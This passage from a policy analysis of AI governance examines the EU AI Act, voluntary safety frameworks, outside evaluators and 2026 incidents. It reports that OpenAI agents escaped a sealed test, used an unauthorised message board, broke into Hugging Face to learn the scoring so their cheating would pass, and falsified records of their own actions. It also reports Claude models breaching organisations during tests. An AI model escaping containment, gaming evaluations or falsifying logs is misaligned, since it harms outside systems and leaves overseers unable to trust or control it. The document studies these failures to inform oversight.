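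In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

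In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information.

Any case may depend on whether the Act covers what a company does before it releases a model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, although Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks. American drug law had a similar gap before 1962.

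No effect on harm is visible yet. When the break-ins happened, both companies had signed the code, and their duties under the Act had applied for most of a year. The code didn't prevent the break-ins, but nobody knows whether there would have been more without it. Four months of enforcement is also too short a period to judge by, and a rise in reported incidents in 2027 might only reflect better reporting.

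The Commission also depends on the companies for most of what it knows. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter signed by three research and advocacy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, the Commission could end up like Gujarat's pollution board, with severe penalties but unreliable information.

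The Advisory Forum, the Act's broader body, has had even less time. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it elected two chairs, adopted rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for its advice.

The newest part of the law, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Fines can reach €35m or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The ban's effect may be easier to measure than the code's, because the harm is specific and victims can often recognise it.

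### What European rules may cost

The AI Act is too new for a good study of its costs, so economists look to an earlier European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since May 2018, the GDPR has restricted what companies may do with personal data, with fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel estimated the GDPR's effect on mobile apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They then modelled which apps people would use and when developers would find it worthwhile to launch one, and estimated that the regulation reduces both app use and the consumer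 surplus from apps by about a third in the long run.

The loss is large because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If the cost of compliance deters half of all developers, users lose about half of the apps that would have become very popular. Users would lose little if the cost deterred only the developers with the worst ideas.

These numbers may not reflect the GDPR's effect alone, because Google tightened its own rules for the store over the same period, which could also have removed apps. Developers worldwide serve European customers, so there was no clearly unaffected group to compare with. In *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022), a review of GDPR studies, Garrett Johnson identifies this as a general difficulty, along with uneven compliance and enforcement. He finds that most of the research reports harm to companies, but that some also shows real improvements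 in privacy. Janssen and her co-authors measured the harm but did not put a value on those improvements.

The result is probably a poor guide to the code of practice, whose strictest commitments apply to a few very large companies. It is more relevant to the AI Act's "high-risk" rules, which cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, and which will affect many small software companies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for most such uses. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028.

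The official reasons for the Commission's proposal are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Making companies comply before they know the standards could well be expensive without making anyone safer. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* attributes much of the proposal to lobbying, based on a comparison with the industry's published positions. Both explanations could be true, since the industry could have used the delay in the standards to get what it wanted.

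The effects of the postponement may last longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin will generally have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches a similar product a month later would have to meet them from the start.

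## Frontier laboratories under their own rules, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to the middle of 2026, the leading AI laboratories worked mostly under safety rules they had written themselves. Their record is the most direct evidence on developer-led governance of frontier models. It is an imperfect test, because the laboratories sometimes invited outside testers, and California and the European Union had begun to require companies to put their rules in writing.

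### What a safety framework promises

A frontier safety framework is a company's own policy for controlling catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

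Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. The company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and tests its models. It promises to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. In the stricter frameworks, it also promises to stop work if it can't add them. The company also decides whether a test result counts as crossing the threshold.

Such promises can change what a company does. According to Anthropic (2026), its policy required extra protection for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company developed filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and it activated the full set of protections in May 2025. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better safeguards, though nobody outside the company can check what it would have built without the policy.

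### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to share information about risks, protect their models' weights, report what the models can and can't do, and have outsiders test them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13 per cent.

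Companies did best where disclosure also helps to sell the product. All 16 described what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven earned nothing for protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five had full marks.)

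A score of zero does not prove neglect, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and describing their defences in detail may help a thief. The scoring also took some judgement. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed only about three-quarters of the time, and the team then settled the disagreements.

The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before July 2023. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

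### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how much companies had promised in the first place. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company at the median could triple its score to 54 per cent by copying the best provision among the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

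The provisions for independent scrutiny were particularly uneven.

| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Risk committee of the board | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
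| Promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These marks rate the content of the documents. Anthropic's 75 per cent for external audit reflects roughly yearly reviews of whether the company followed its procedures, but these reviews don't assess whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI's 90 per cent reflects a board committee's power to demand information from managers and the board's power to reverse their decisions. The evaluators work for SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They also deliberately set a demanding benchmark for such a young industry.

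A company can also rewrite its framework when a limit becomes inconvenient. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of cyber abilities. The final framework, published in August, left them out. The timing doesn't prove that Grok 4 was the reason, but nobody outside xAI had the power to make it keep the original thresholds.

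The frameworks were especially weak on loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people may be unable to stop it. The median score for safeguards against this was 6 per cent. Loss of control became the laboratories' most visible problem in 2026.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge.

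The pledge had always been conditional. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic attributes the change partly to the difficulty of knowing when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests can't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. The company also says that governments have moved slowly and that it might be unable to achieve some of the strictest future safeguards alone. Its example is protecting model weights against the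 most capable states, which RAND considers impossible at present.

Competition was the other main reason. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies take the lead, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The old policy had also given the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive duties or a pause.

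The strength of the competition argument depends on how much worse rivals would behave. Suppose two companies each create a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in a year. If one pauses and the other carries on as before, the combined risk falls from about 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The pause increases the risk only if it makes the rival more than twice as dangerous, or if the lost safety research would have prevented an equally large risk. Anthropic's announcement includes no estimate of these effects.

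If Anthropic's argument is right, it is a serious objection to developer-led governance, because only a rule that binds every company would let any of them pause without falling behind the others. Williams and Freund therefore think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a report on its models' overall risk, published every three to six months, and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not firm commitments. It kept its existing safeguards. A risk report requires review by an outside expert only under narrow conditions, and Anthropic appoints the reviewer.

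Opinions of the change differ. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust laboratories' promises at all. Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to prefer an honest policy to a pledge they had never expected the company to keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

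Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions by 8 July. Few legislatures could amend rules that quickly. Quick revision helps developers fix badly designed rules, but it also makes it easy to abandon rules that have become expensive to follow.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of a laboratory's own controls came that same month. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with a set of difficult problems called ExploitGym. It intended its AI agents (models that take many actions on their own) to work separately and without internet access. The agents found unauthorised ways to communicate and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to see what the models could do.

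The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
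| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, and testing resumes after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
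| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents carried out the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face therefore found the attack before OpenAI did. It had contained the intrusion and reported it to the police by the time OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware reports a ten-day delay before OpenAI told Hugging Face. For most of that time OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so the delay reflects poor monitoring more than secrecy.

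The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also reached systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and to a user of another service. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The known harm was to companies' computers and private data, but similar access to a hospital's systems could have hurt people.

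The failure resembles Boeing's handling of MCAS in one respect. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen a warning sign weeks earlier, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Boeing's engineers had a financial reason to keep quiet, whereas OpenAI describes internal confusion. But that is OpenAI's own account, and METR, the testing organisation that investigated the incident, did not examine the company's response.

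OpenAI was well placed to find some of the causes because it had the training records. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. Agents had also kept looking for other ways to succeed when they could not do so honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, some of which may be impossible, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed with each other.

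### Incidents at other laboratories and in Australia

Anthropic searched its own records, found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, so a break-in could have gone unnoticed for three months or more. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

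Three cases in 141,000 test runs is about one in 47,000. If every run were equally risky, an outside evaluator who examined 1,000 of them would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the three. Finding these cases reliably required access to nearly all the records, which only Anthropic had in July 2026.

In June, OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to California's complaint against the company, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The public learned of this only after the Hugging Face attack, so disclosure took at least several weeks. This is a clear example of external harm, because the Australian authorities had no part in the tests and no say in how OpenAI ran them.

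In the weeks after the attack, Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Many may have harmed nobody, but they make it unlikely that the problem comes from one company being unusually careless.

Outside firms contributed to some of the failures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigured tests from Irregular, a security-testing company. Outsiders also wrote ExploitGym and mistakenly included impossible problems. Involving another organisation can therefore add a source of error, particularly if each party assumes the other has checked that the test is sealed off.

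### What outsiders found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

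METR found that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Early reports had described it as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents could already produce answers. In about 7 per cent of the records examined, agents had also falsified some of the evidence of their own actions, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for any overseer, inside or outside the company, who relies on such records.

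It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI had missed. The company had already described the message board in public, and its own report drew partly on METR's work. The outsiders contributed most clearly by insisting on better evidence. They had planned to stay for two days, but after they questioned how OpenAI had selected the records and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set.

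OpenAI chose the dates and questions for METR's investigation, excluded its own response from it, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced the drafting. METR could see internal information and publish most of what it found, but it had no power to demand records or order changes.

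The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next leading model, before its release. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, was 6.3 per cent. Astra ran without OpenAI's usual filters against cyber misuse, so its figure does not describe the public product. The result suggests that a more capable model can be much more likely to exceed its instructions, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff already knew this.

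NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state had subpoenaed OpenAI in October. OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

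### When the developers stopped themselves

Laboratories also held back their own models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and spent more on monitoring its agents. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

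OpenAI then shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is probably the best evidence for developer-led governance in the period, because the company found the fault before the public was exposed to it and gave up the sales from a new model without waiting for a regulator to order it.

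By then, however, the company was under heavy outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena in August, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes joint demands from several states. The July failure had also harmed OpenAI, whose agents had compromised the company's own systems. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had a similar motive to prevent accidents at their own plants. OpenAI's restraint after July is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat a danger that fell only on outsiders and attracted no publicity.

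OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its board's safety committee would oversee the review of the attack. OpenAI's framework earned one of the highest scores for board oversight, and the committee already existed when agents first misbehaved in May. But its powers were of little use while warnings stayed several levels below it in the company.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking the state's law against unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a large number of people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. Bonta blames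 a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising concerns.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated with the attorney general and will continue to. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

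Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's view that the problem is general, but a danger shared by the whole industry can still be foreseeable. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The court may have to decide whether a careful developer would have recognised those signals at the time, a kind of judgement that Shavell expects courts to find difficult in research and development.

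California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Eighty violations would cost a defendant $200,000, although the state may count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to hand over profits, would matter far more. California sued even though its officials had a financial reason to go easy on the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

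At least eight other states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. If even some of the states' allegations are true, ordinary conversations may have harmed people more seriously than any of the known break-ins. Frontier safety frameworks focus on catastrophic risks and barely cover such harms.

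### The missing comparison

No laboratory was building comparable models under a licensing system or a permanent outside inspector, so nobody can say how many break-ins formal oversight would have prevented. Comparing the laboratories with each other is also misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest in both studies, and both later reported break-ins. Their frameworks are unlikely to have caused the break-ins. These companies build some of the most capable models, test them intensively and publish some of what they find, so they have more incidents to report.

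Comparing incidents over time has similar problems. Most of the known incidents came after Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, but the models were also becoming more capable, and companies searched much harder for incidents after July. Most of the break-ins happened in tests, and neither the old pledge nor the new policy would necessarily have stopped them.

The individual cases can still rule out some strong claims. Developers do sometimes hold back a valuable model because of their own tests, so the claim that they never put safety ahead of sales is false. Hugging Face noticed the attack more than a week before OpenAI realised that it was responsible, so a company's knowledge of its own systems does not make outside scrutiny unnecessary.

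For a better comparison, every laboratory would need to count incidents the same way and report how many tests it had run. OpenAI's 80 losses of control can't be compared with Anthropic's three break-ins, because they are different kinds of event and OpenAI's total number of runs is not public. With common definitions, researchers could at least compare laboratories that tested models of similar ability but gave outsiders different amounts of access.

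A duty to report unauthorised internet access would have applied to OpenAI from late May, about six weeks before the attack. A report would have helped only if the overseer who received it had enough expertise to see what the message board meant and the power to stop the tests. OpenAI's staff saw the signs and kept the tests running, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

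## Outside evaluators enter the laboratories and the law

In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access to a laboratory's models, systems and staff. Later that month, six companies signed an agreement at the White House to work with external auditors. How much these arrangements add to self-governance depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see and publish, and whether anyone can stop a release.

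### From pledges to contracts

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Anthropic announced the field's first embedded partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators will have access similar to an employee's. But Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's sales. Neither company's press release mentioned this conflict. Anthropic also uses other reviewers, including METR, which published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November.

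Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. The company had already tried something similar on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only on OpenAI's premises, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

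OpenAI received a 61-page report on this pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not reveal where it had made cuts, so readers can't tell how much is missing.

METR had better terms for an earlier project, its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter secureainow, recommends the project as a model for Congress, partly because the companies had no right to approve the final report.

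METR published this warning about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning is evidence that outsiders with inside information can recognise a closely related danger in advance, although METR did not predict that attack. METR could not make the companies act on the warning.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company told him the reason was his communication with METR but gave no details. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking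 too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

OpenAI disputes their account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that an investigation found all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It declined to argue the details in public, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

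Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators. That would be a serious loss, because staff may know about a problem long before any report mentions it, as some at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It will give them some of the material its own researchers use, which, according to ITPro, includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

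| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It may speak only to approved employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
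| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will send six people for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI intend a longer one in early 2027. These projects are substantial, but the assessors have far less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Boeing's unit members faced comparable restrictions on contacting the FAA.

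OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo's terms contain some real protections. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions.

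Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, but no document records this. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but may not repeat the claim. This rule protects OpenAI from both rumours and true but undocumented accusations.

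The scope of the assessments may be a bigger problem than access. As thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed work is narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

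Goodfire's position is particularly awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help with training may well make OpenAI's models safer, but much of it is more like technical assistance than an independent check.

### The White House Accord

Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

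1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

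The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. The Accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, how the auditor should test the controls, and whether anyone outside the company will read the report. The board committee could stop a release if the company's rules gave it that power, but the Accord does not specify what the committee must do after a bad finding.

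On 3 December, the administration and the companies set a timetable. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to meet by then. An auditor hired at the December deadline may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to check against.

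The table compares the Accord with OpenAI's agreements and METR's May report.

| | METR's Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI's agreements | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The companies agreed to admit METR | OpenAI | The company |
| Who pays | METR took no fee | METR takes no fee | The company hires the auditor |
| What it may see | Internal models and information about their use | Agreed models, data and staff | Not specified |
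| What it may publish | Its report, without the companies' approval | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | Not specified |
| Can the evaluator stop a release? | No | No | No |

In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Government officials examine the models instead of an auditor hired by the company, but developers can decline to take part.

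All these arrangements are narrow, because they bring in technical specialists, consultants or officials and give no vote to the people a model might harm. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a broader exercise, in which the government's new Super Intelligence Force will work with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and companies. The Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

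### Disclosure and audits in state law

State laws can make oversight binding without requiring outside evaluation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1m and later ones up to $3m.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack within about two days of discovering it, so the 72-hour rule would have helped only if the agents' earlier internet access had also counted as a serious incident. A company can report only the dangers it has recognised, but an outside evaluator may find ones it has missed.

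Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. NPR reports that the nonprofit Fathom has pushed for legislation on "independent verification organizations", a name that no longer refers to stakeholders.

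An advantage of the original design was that a public official would decide which bodies were fit to certify models. But if a developer could choose among them, it would have a reason to pick the most lenient, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. The legal protection would make a lenient certificate especially harmful. If the certifier missed a danger, victims would find it harder to win a lawsuit, so in Shavell's terms liability would be weaker where regulation had failed.

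The 2025 version of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by auditors. A register would help customers identify auditors with a record of complaints, but few people outside an audited company would know enough to recognise a bad audit.

NPR reported around the time of the Accord that no law required third-party evaluation, though Illinois's SB 315 appears to be an exception. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. If a law did require companies to hire outside evaluators, the companies would still control most of the negotiation unless the law also set terms for the evaluators' access, time and publication.

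### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, would have auditors use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including models the company uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

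- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to take much less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

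Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches agents that get onto the internet without permission. An auditor at level 1 might test the monitor on records the company supplies. At level 2, the auditor might choose the records, interview the staff who handle alerts and check what happened after earlier warnings. At level 4, the auditor would also need strong evidence that the company had not hidden or altered any records.

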